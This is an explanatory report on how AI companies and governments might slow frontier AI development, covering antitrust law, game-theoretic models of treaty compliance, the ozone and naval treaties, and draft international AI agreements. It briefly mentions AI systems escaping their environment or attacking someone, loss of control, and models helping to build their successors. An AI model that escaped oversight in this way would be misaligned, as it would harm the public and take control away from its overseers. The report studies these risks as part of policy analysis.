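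It is too early to know whether rivals will copy any of this. The day before, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for its Gemini models' progress. OpenAI responded on 30 November with an essay by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human abilities. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

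OpenAI favours measuring capability by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between. Lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist had already published the company's scores, and Amodei welcomed the measure. A shared number would make it easier to agree on a limit, but a limit on perplexity would miss new abilities that a model gained from better tools or from working in a large team. OpenAI has given up nothing for the proposal so far. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

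### The Race to the Top

Amodei argues that one company's restraint can spread without a law, through what he calls a Race to the Top. In his account, a company shows by example that responsible practices are possible, and "market-like forces" push others to adopt them. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward, and that he sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

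The history of safety frameworks gives him some support. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Governments were also pressing for such documents by then, so it is hard to say how much Anthropic's example influenced the other two.

Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this harm outweighs the strategy's benefits. Anthropic's push for the lead draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes. He also worries a little about the recruits' stories, because a candidate who wants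 to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is proud of.

The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to who is proposing the slowdown. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Anthropic's possible gain from a slowdown does not make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason for outsiders to look at who sets the pace and who checks it.

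The Race to the Top suits practices that recruits and customers can see and that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a test result. Slowing down uses up a company's lead, and by Amodei's own account a company that falls behind has less influence on its rivals' practices. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader similarly has less room for caution as its lead shrinks. A six-week delay at a company with a lead of perhaps a few months fits that pattern, as does Anthropic's promise to delay mainly when it is ahead. Voluntary restraint of this kind can gain weeks, and it becomes harder as rivals catch up.

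### Why rivals may not simply agree

The companies could get more time by signing a contract that none of them will train a more capable model for, say, six months. Such a contract could well be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a plain agreement among competitors to limit output much like price-fixing, condemning it without asking whether its purpose was good.

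American courts have rejected safety as a justification for agreements that limit competition. An association of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck the ban down. It held that companies could not defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful, because that was a question for Congress.

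Agreements to slow a technology have also led to antitrust action against companies. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. A judge might see an agreement between AI companies differently, because they would be delaying something they believe endangers the public, while the carmakers were delaying something that protected it. But few company lawyers would want to rely on that, because in the United States anyone who suffers losses from an illegal agreement can sue for three times the amount.

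Antitrust law still allows each company to slow down on its own, and it allows companies to share safety research and usually to agree on technical standards. They may also jointly ask the government for a rule that they could not lawfully adopt themselves, which helps explain why the July letter was addressed to Washington. Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging", and Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, mentioned antitrust as one of the difficulties.

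Governments could remove the antitrust obstacle. Congress could exempt an agreement on pacing, and the Defense Production Act already lets companies that join certain government-sponsored agreements defend themselves against antitrust claims. European law permits some restrictive agreements whose benefits reach consumers. But rivals who meet to decide how fast to release models could also use the meeting to fix prices, so officials would have to attend, and the exemption would have to cover only safety limits. Even then, it would allow companies to cooperate without requiring them to, so a company that preferred to race could stay out.

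### Binding every company in one country

A law removes that choice for every company within its reach. Amodei's second essay argues for one on the ground that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, even if the others operate safely. His outline for a US federal law has five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh describe:

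- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, and also training or internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give outsiders the access that Anthropic has granted voluntarily.
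- **A speed limit.** A much more capable model would have to wait before developers could use it to improve its successors.
- **Pacing.** A company could not train or deploy a model above a given capability without matching progress in safety and security.

Only companies at or near the frontier would fall under these rules. Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they obeyed the law. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points. In June, Anthropic similarly wanted state rules to stand unless Congress passed something at least as strict, Quartz (2026) reported.

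The rules already in force are weaker. The table compares them with the two main American proposals.

| | Position in December 2026 | Main requirement | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | None |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | The Commission can restrict or recall a model on the EU market |
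| Amodei's outline | Proposal | Testing, embedded evaluators and limits on pace | Covers release, internal use and training |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September 2026, not passed | No superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development | A ban |

Both laws in force use compute thresholds, amounts of compute above which a rule applies. California's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, and its strictest duties apply only to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million. The EU presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, needs the stricter rules.

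California has brought voluntary promises closer to binding, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework now breaks the law. But the developer still writes the framework, and can change it if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. If the framework has a clause that lets the company relax its safeguards when rivals are careless, the company may be able to do so without breaking the framework. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is unlikely to deter a company like OpenAI, which was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September.

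The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Any company that wants to sell its model in Europe has to comply, so the Act also applies to American and Chinese developers that sell there. The Act constrains a company much less when it never releases a model and uses it only to build the next one. Neither law sets a waiting period for such use, and Amodei's speed limit is meant to add one.

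Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, want to go much further than Amodei. Their bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and it would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. A ban avoids arguments about how fast to develop AI, but people would argue instead about what counts as a precursor. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable. The two sides overlap on recursive self-improvement, since Casar has called a narrower ban on it a priority for the next Congress.

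It is uncertain whether such a law will be enacted in the United States. Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, have promised to make AI a top priority, and companies are lobbying over what the rules should contain. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever Democrats pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may be ready to cooperate after seeing the results of inaction.

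A federal law would change the payoffs between OpenAI and Anthropic but not those between the United States and China. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He wants to protect it with tighter controls on chip exports and better security against theft, while the United States talks to China about safety. Without such measures, an American slowdown longer than the lead would put Chinese developers ahead. In Gan's model, the labs do best at a shared pace that takes over four years longer than racing. If safety research takes even roughly that long, no single country can provide the time by slowing only its own companies.

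## When do rivals keep an agreement that nobody can force on them?

A court could enforce a lawful contract between Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down, but no court can hold the United States and China to an agreement. Anything they sign has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party would choose to keep it without being forced. Economists have worked out when such agreements hold, mostly for pollution treaties, and much of the reasoning carries over to AI.

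### Cheating now and paying later

In a single prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. But governments deal with each other year after year, so a country that cheats today may be punished later. Suppose two countries face the same choice every period and agree to show restraint. Each also warns that if it catches the other racing, it will race from then on. In each period, a country's payoff is *T* if it races against a restrained rival, *R* if both show restraint, and *P* if both race. In the payoff table these were 5, 3 and 1.

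Let *L* be the number of periods before the rival notices the cheating. Let δ (delta) be the weight a country puts on the next period compared with this one, so at δ = 0.9 a payoff of 10 next period is worth 9 now.

- Keeping the agreement is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R / (1 − δ).
- Cheating brings T for L periods and P ever after, which adds up to [T(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L] / (1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good when R ≥ T(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L, which rearranges to

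δ^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is 0.5. At δ = 0.9, the agreement holds if cheating goes unnoticed for up to six periods (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53), but not for seven (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). At δ = 0.7, the limit is one period.

The chance that the race will end soon lowers δ, just as impatience does. A government that sees a 10% chance each quarter that the race will be over by the next one, whatever it does, has reason to discount the next quarter by 10%. People who expect superintelligence soon therefore have less reason to rely on a threat of future punishment. A bigger prize for cheating also makes the agreement harder to sustain. If T rises from 5 to 50, the right-hand side rises to 0.96, and at δ = 0.9 a government does better by cheating even if its rival notices after one period.

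The threat to punish a violation by racing forever is also open to doubt. Racing hurts the punishing country too, and both countries would gain by making up, so a cheater may expect forgiveness. The economist Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied repeated agreements that the parties would not want to renegotiate after a violation, and found that they achieve little when many countries share the problem. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, likewise doubt that states could easily use harsh permanent punishments against each other.

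### When one cheat can win the race

The formula assumes that a country caught cheating returns to an even race, with a payoff of 1 per period. If one successful cheat wins the race permanently, the cheater gets 5 in every period and nobody can punish it. Keeping the agreement yields only 3 per period, so no value of δ makes it the better choice. A more patient government has even more reason to cheat, because it cares more about a lasting prize.

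Between these extremes, let *w* be the chance that the cheater's lead has become permanent by the time the rival notices. The condition becomes δ^L × (1 − w) ≥ 0.5. At δ = 0.9, a *w* of 30% cuts the longest tolerable delay from six periods to three. If *w* is above 50%, the condition fails however patient the rivals are.

A lead can also last without being decisive. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, shows that hidden progress makes joint restraint harder. In the paper, if the agreed pace is half of full speed, a firm that secretly runs at full speed for six months gains a lead of three months of full-speed progress. It keeps that lead even if its rival then races as fast as it can. When the risk of disaster is intermediate, joint restraint holds only if progress becomes visible within a certain time. When the risk is high enough, restraint survives any delay, because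 each firm would rather hold back whatever the other does.

Even while everyone complies with an agreement, the time available to respond to future cheating can shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If the follower starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to overtake the paused leader, because it learns less from the leader as it catches up. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and compute doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating after a year needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7, although the visible gap has not changed.

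Inspectors then have to find violations faster, which makes inspection more expensive until it costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspection extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and no agreement could start even at the original inspection cost.

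Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the dates. The results also assume that a temporary lead is useful in itself. In the main example, a follower that overtakes the paused leader still finishes the race second, because the leader restarts with far better research capacity. The clock runs only because compute keeps growing, so an agreement that froze the stock of chips as well as the models would largely stop it.

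The threat to resume racing can be less believable when a race is very dangerous. If racing again would probably end in catastrophe, a leader who catches the follower cheating may prefer to keep waiting, and the follower can count on that. When Gan sets the risk of catastrophe in a race at 80%, the threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. The agreement can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

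### Rivals who would rather stop

At the World Economic Forum, Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said "I think so," and Amodei agreed. Rivals with those preferences have a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each would support a pause if sure that the others would pause too.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this case with two racing firms, each of which can stop permanently at any time. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. If the firms find out slowly, both may race until disaster, each correctly expecting the other to continue.

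Suspicion has a similar effect. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop racing. When trust is low, every equilibrium (an outcome in which neither firm would gain by changing its own plan) ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, the firms may stop immediately or race to the end. Faster detection can even do harm here, because a firm then loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops.

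In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad a loss of control would have to be before two states prefer to pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. If the states consider catastrophe only moderately bad compared with winning, both race. If they consider it bad enough, both pause without needing assurance about the other. In between, each may be willing to pause only if the other does, or the leader may pause while the laggard races on because it sees its one chance to get ahead. It takes the most fear of catastrophe to stop states that are nearly level.

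In this model, governments' beliefs about the danger are what matter. Roussel and colleagues think concern is rising, citing polls and open letters such as the 2023 call for a six-month pause. But signing a letter is weak evidence of willingness to stop. Elon Musk signed that one and launched xAI a few months later.

A clear leader may not want to sign a treaty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that a country with an 80% chance of winning could still benefit from joining, given plausible values for the prize and the risk, and suggests that the laggard could offer concessions if it would not. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that if superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, rivals who understand this have a reason to attack before it exists, so the argument for racing is also an argument for verified cooperation.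 Together with Gan's results, this makes an agreement hard to time, because a large lead makes the leader reluctant to sign and a small one makes the agreement harder to keep.

### Why broad treaties often achieve little

With many countries, each can also stay out and leave the restraint to the others. Barrett's model of treaties shows how much this matters. Suppose each of 20 countries that shows restraint gives up 2.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to every country, itself included. A country that shows restraint alone has a net loss of 1.5, but if all 20 do, each has a net gain of 20 − 2.5 = 17.5.

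The countries first decide whether to join. The members then do whatever is best for them as a group, and the outsiders do nothing, because that is best for each of them.

| Members | Each member gains | Each outsider gains | What happens if one member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, because acting would lose 0.5 each | 0 | Nothing changes |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | The other two stop, so the leaver drops to 0 |
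| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | The other three carry on, so the leaver rises to 3 |
| 20 | 17.5 | None left | The other 19 carry on, so the leaver rises to 19 |

Only the treaty with three members is both effective and stable. No member wants to leave, and no outsider wants to join, because becoming the fourth member would cut its gain from 3 to 1.5. The treaty needs three members because, under the rule used in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (Barrett, 2016), members act once their number exceeds the cost divided by the benefit, which is 2.5 here.

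The same rule explains why broad coalitions form mainly where they add little, and why countries leave when cooperation is worth a lot. If the cost were 19.5, the treaty would need all 20 countries, and all would stay because any departure would end it. But each would gain only 0.5. Differences between countries do not necessarily help. Grabisch and colleagues cite work in which large coalitions form only by including countries with little to contribute.

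Osmani and Tol object that the basic model, which predicts small coalitions, cannot explain treaties with very wide membership. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, show that this prediction depends on the assumed shape of the costs, and that other shapes allow coalitions of any size. Barrett, in *Consensus Treaties*, argues that countries often do better by choosing terms modest enough for everyone to join. For AI, that might mean a short waiting period that every country developing AI accepts instead of a long pause that half of them refuse.

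Very few countries can currently build frontier AI, which makes an agreement easier to sustain. Given the costs and benefits above, all of them would join if there were only three, but one would stay out if there were four.

But an outsider in the pollution model merely fails to help, whereas an outsider in AI could win the race or cause the disaster that the members gave something up to prevent. A treaty that includes three of four rivals may therefore be worth nothing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) predicts that the United States and China together could bring in other developers or hold them back. That becomes harder as dangerous systems get cheaper to build. Barrett's model also assumes that members comply. With two or three suspicious rivals, getting them to comply is probably harder than getting them to join.

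### Known and unknown danger lines

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested whether a shared danger can make people cooperate without enforcement. The experiment put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips that cost €0.10 each and up to ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the players announced a non-binding target for the group and a non-binding pledge for themselves.

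In other groups, the loss (between €10 and €20), the threshold (between 100 and 200 chips), or both were unknown. A computerised wheel picked the unknown values after everyone had contributed. Each version had ten groups.

| | Average contribution | Groups certain to avoid disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and threshold known | 150.9 chips | 8 of 10 |
| Loss unknown | 155.5 chips | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold unknown | 77.2 chips | 0 of 10 |
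| Both unknown | 79.9 chips | 0 of 10 |

Of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold, 16 were certain to suffer the loss. The other four had at least an 80% chance of it, and all four suffered it after the wheel was spun.

The incentives explain the collapse. With a known threshold, if a player's nine partners each give 15 chips, the player can also give 15, for €6, and avoid losing €15. Giving any less triggers the loss for the whole group. With an unknown threshold, one more chip in the uncertain range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the player, plus the usual €0.05, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so each player would like someone else to buy it.

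When players knew the threshold, 98% gave at least what they had pledged. When only the threshold was unknown, they proposed higher targets, but 82% gave less than they had pledged. Each of the two failures with full knowledge came from a single player who contributed far less than promised.

Several campaigns have called for "red lines" in AI, meaning capabilities or uses that nobody may pursue. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when the threshold is known, "nature herself enforces" the agreement. Nobody knows at what point people would lose control of an AI system, so today's developers are in the position of the student groups that failed, who also didn't know the threshold. Persuading governments that the outcome would be terrible may get them to agree on a goal, but the students didn't fail because they were unsure how large the loss would be.

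Governments can draw a line themselves, for instance at a certain amount of compute, so that everyone knows where it is and violations are easier to define. But this gives countries no new reason to comply, because one that goes slightly over will usually suffer nothing. The parties therefore still need inspection and penalties.

Safety research could do more for diplomacy by narrowing the range in which the dangerous threshold might lie. In a later experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation succeeds when this uncertainty is small and fails when it exceeds a certain level. The range therefore only has to be narrow enough to stay below that level. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that even an uncertain threshold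 produces more cooperation than no threshold.

The students' game differs from an AI race in two ways, one that makes cooperation easier in the race and one that makes it harder. Each of the ten students received a tenth of what their chips were worth to the group, whereas each of two superpowers would receive about half, which makes uncertainty less harmful. But a superpower that broke an agreement could gain power over its rival, while a student who kept their chips only saved a few euros.

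### Promises that bind only if others join

A country can avoid being the only one to hold back by making its promise conditional. Suppose countries A and B can each sign a pledge of restraint that takes effect only if both sign. If B signs, A gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing. If B refuses, both race and A gets 1 either way. Signing is never worse than refusing and may be much better. The companies' safety frameworks contain roughly the reverse, a commitment that applies from the start but releases the company when a rival is careless.

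The pledge has to be binding once it takes effect, or both countries are back in the original dilemma. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* studies a related arrangement in which each country promises to add to its own effort in proportion to the other's. It concludes that such promises are "cheap talk" if countries are free to go back on them. Conditional promises therefore solve the problem of who goes first, but other parts of an agreement have to detect and punish violations.

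Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries join, as *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) notes. In the example with 20 countries, a treaty that required all 20 would give each a choice between gaining 17.5 and gaining nothing. But if one country refused, the other 19 would still gain 16.5 each by going ahead without it, so a country that expects them to do so can hold out for a free ride. The requirement is more believable when the treaty would be useless without the missing country, and an AI agreement would be nearly useless if either the United States or China stayed out.

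### What the ozone treaty did, and why AI is different

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. It began with 24 countries. All UN members later ratified it, and the world phased out CFCs by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*.

The protocol would take effect only when at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it. Article 4, as published by the UN Environment Programme, required members to ban, within a year, imports of these chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later to ban imports of products containing them.

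The two rules work well together. In the 20-country example, each member could also stop some trade with each outsider, with a loss of 0.2 to both sides. When 13 others have joined, a country would then get 10.4 by staying out and 10.3 by joining, because joining also restricts its trade with the six that remain outside. When 14 others have joined, it would get 11.2 by staying out and 11.5 by joining. Each new member after that increases the advantage of joining. A minimum participation rule can get a treaty to that tipping point before any country has to meet its obligations. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that trade restrictions turned the ozone problem from a prisoner's dilemma into one where countries wanted to join as long as they expected others to.

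The comparison with AI is weaker because the temptation to break an agreement was much smaller with CFCs. They were a small part of any economy, and chemical companies could develop substitutes. An American government analysis at the time found that the United States would benefit from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. No country expected to dominate the world by producing more of them. A government that expects superintelligence to give it such dominance may accept any loss of trade that other countries can impose.

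Trade rules would also be harder to apply to AI. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but a medicine or an aircraft part designed with a forbidden AI model looks like any other. The ozone treaty's members faced a mild form of this problem with goods made using the chemicals but not containing them, and UNEP lists a decision on the feasibility of restricting such goods. AI services can cross borders as data, with no goods to inspect. Chips are a better target because they are physical objects, but stopping a rival from getting them is different from offering it trade in return for joining.

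The biggest difference is how late a response to cheating can come and still work. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again, and the ozone layer's recovery was delayed only slightly. The treaty survived roughly six years of undetected cheating because ozone damage builds up slowly and the cheaters gained no lasting advantage. In Gan's example, a country that cheated on an AI pause would have overtaken its rival within a year.

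## What would an international AI agreement contain, and who might sign it?

The ozone treaty listed chemicals that its members agreed to phase out, but people who want an AI treaty disagree about what it should require. Some want a halt, in which nobody trains a more capable general-purpose model until researchers know how to make one safe. Others want to slow development, for example through Amodei's waiting period before a new model may help build its successor. A narrower ban would allow most development but forbid particular uses or capabilities, such as giving an AI system control of nuclear weapons. Under the most modest proposals, governments would only warn each other when an AI system escapes or attacks someone.

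What a government would gain by cheating largely determines how hard each of these is to agree on. A government that hears about a rival's escaped AI system can protect itself, and the rival usually loses little by sharing the news, so both have a reason to keep exchanging warnings. In 1995 countries banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, but other military lasers stayed legal, so armies gave up little. A halt would require each side to stop pursuing something it may expect to decide the contest.

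### Five drafts

Most of the detailed draft agreements would halt training above some amount of compute. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Companies could keep running their existing models.

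*A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2024) proposes preventing superintelligence for 20 years. It would forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems, systems that can break out of their environment, and systems whose developers cannot predict their behaviour well enough to bound it. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) for building powerful AI tools but not systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list the same compute limits for both proposals, a ban above 10²⁷ FLOP and a licence requirement above 10²⁵. Both proposals also cap the speed of a single computing cluster, at very roughly the speed of 10,000 H100 chips in *A Narrow Path* and 100,000 in *Keep the Future Human*.

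Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button". Chips would stop working after a licensed amount of computation, and governments would set quotas for chip production, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled drugs. The quotas would also limit the pace of AI development. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the chip mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed.

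Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty that would pause only models found to be dangerous. Government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and examine any model above it periodically during its development. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the country concerned would have to pause that model. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

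| Draft | Training banned above | Permission or monitoring above | Who joins first | How it changes or ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | United States and China | No end date; the two founders can change it or lift it |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | National laws come first, then a treaty | Aims at 20 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | In practice, the United States and China | Lasts until people can keep such systems under control |
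| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, as Koopmanschap and Barten read it | Not set | No fixed list; chip-producing countries have the main role | Experts revise the limit regularly |
| Scholefield and colleagues | No fixed limit | For safety institutes to set | Must include the United States and China | Safety institutes revise the threshold |

The proposed limits on training compute range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of 1,000. By MIRI's figures, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach the lower limit in under three hours and the higher one in almost four months. MIRI would ban training at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU only presumes that a model needs stricter rules.

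Proposed limits have also risen over time. In 2023 Miotti and Akash Wasil wanted regulation to start at 10²¹ FLOP, according to the review by Scholefield and colleagues, whereas licensing in *A Narrow Path* starts at 10,000 times that level. Training methods improved, so a given amount of compute produced more capability, which was a reason to lower the limits. Drafters may have raised them instead because they were reluctant to outlaw models that people already used.

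### The MIRI draft, article by article

| Article | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| I. Purpose | No member builds superintelligence or allows work that brings it materially closer. |
| II. Definitions | Superintelligence means AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build it. |
| III. Coalition | The United States and China form the first Executive Council, and each has a veto. A technical body does the daily work. |
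| IV. Training | Nobody trains above 10²⁴ FLOP, or adds more than 10²³ to an existing model. Above 10²², American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing. |
| V. Chips | Within 120 days, countries bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth) into monitored facilities. Owners keep their chips. |
| VI. Chip production | Members track new chips from the factory and normally refuse to sell them to non-members. |
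| VII. Chip use | Inspectors check what the chips are doing. Operators switch off any that inspectors cannot check. |
| VIII. Research | Members ban or monitor research into more capable general AI, cheaper or more dispersed training, and better AI chips. |
| IX. Checks on research | Each country punishes banned research. American and Chinese officials may interview researchers. |
| X. Information | Members share intelligence and offer whistleblowers asylum. They admit inspectors to suspected sites within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. |
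| XI. Disputes | An accused member acknowledges a complaint within 36 hours and answers it within five days. |
| XII. Protective actions | As a last resort, members may sabotage or attack facilities that are being used to build superintelligence. |
| XIII. Reviews | The technical body tests permitted models to see whether the limits are still low enough. |
| XIV. Revision | The Executive Council amends the text by consensus and holds a review conference every three years. |
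| XV. Withdrawal | A member may leave after 12 months' notice but must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. |

The technical body can allow exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Research on particular applications stays legal if it does not make AI more capable in general. The restrictions could end once researchers have a record of solving safety problems over many years and experts broadly agree that their methods work. MIRI thinks this could take decades.

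Under MIRI's agreement as written, the Executive Council has to approve each inspection of a suspected site by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI used as a model, an inspection by contrast goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. MIRI also has both countries run their own intelligence efforts, but those can only raise suspicions about what is inside a building.

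The draft is also dated. It mainly limits training, because in August 2025 running existing models did not seem to bring superintelligence much closer. MIRI wrote that once models could automate much of AI development, an agreement would have to control their use as well. METR found in November 2026 that AI help had nearly doubled the rate of improvement of Anthropic's models, which suggests that models can already do this or soon will. An agreement signed now would probably need to restrict what companies do with their existing models, which is more intrusive and harder to check than limiting training.

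### How the naval treaties moved the competition

The research ban in Article VIII is the most unusual part of MIRI's draft. The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 help explain why a limit on training alone might not be enough.

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building expensive battleships. In the Washington Treaty of 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to limit the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers. The American, British and Japanese shares were in the ratio 5:5:3, and no new ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty named the ships each country had to scrap, and the countries scrapped them. For more than a decade, the treaty largely stopped the battleship race.

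Competition moved to cruisers, which are smaller than battleships. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not cap their number, so navies built many right up to those limits. The United States and Japan also used the hulls of unfinished battleships and battlecruisers to build aircraft carriers. Two of these, the Japanese carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

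The London Treaty of 1930 closed the gap in the cruiser rules, and designers looked for others. Japan built cruisers that counted as light, with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, and later refitted them with 8-inch guns. Because warships under 600 tons were exempt, Japan put so many weapons on small torpedo boats that one capsized in 1934. Later that year Japan, which resented its smaller share, gave notice that it would leave the Washington Treaty. Britain, the United States and France signed a weaker treaty in 1936 that let them build bigger ships if a country outside the treaty did. In 1937 Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, nearly twice the old maximum size.

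A limit on training compute could push AI competition towards better algorithms. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in just over four years, and a developer could then train it legally. Companies could also let models use more compute on each answer, which a training limit would not cover. MIRI wants to restrict research because it expects this shift.

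The battleship limits still saved a great deal of money, and the cruisers that navies built instead were less powerful. An AI limit is harder to defend on those grounds, because better algorithms could lead to the systems the limit was meant to prevent.

### Who would sign, and what they have agreed so far

Japan's complaint about its share could recur with AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, of roughly 20 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China, although smuggling makes the Chinese number uncertain. Under MIRI's draft, countries would keep their chips and the Executive Council could cap new production, so China might have to accept a small share of the world's AI chips for decades. The United States would give up its lead in developing new models, which MIRI lists among the drawbacks.

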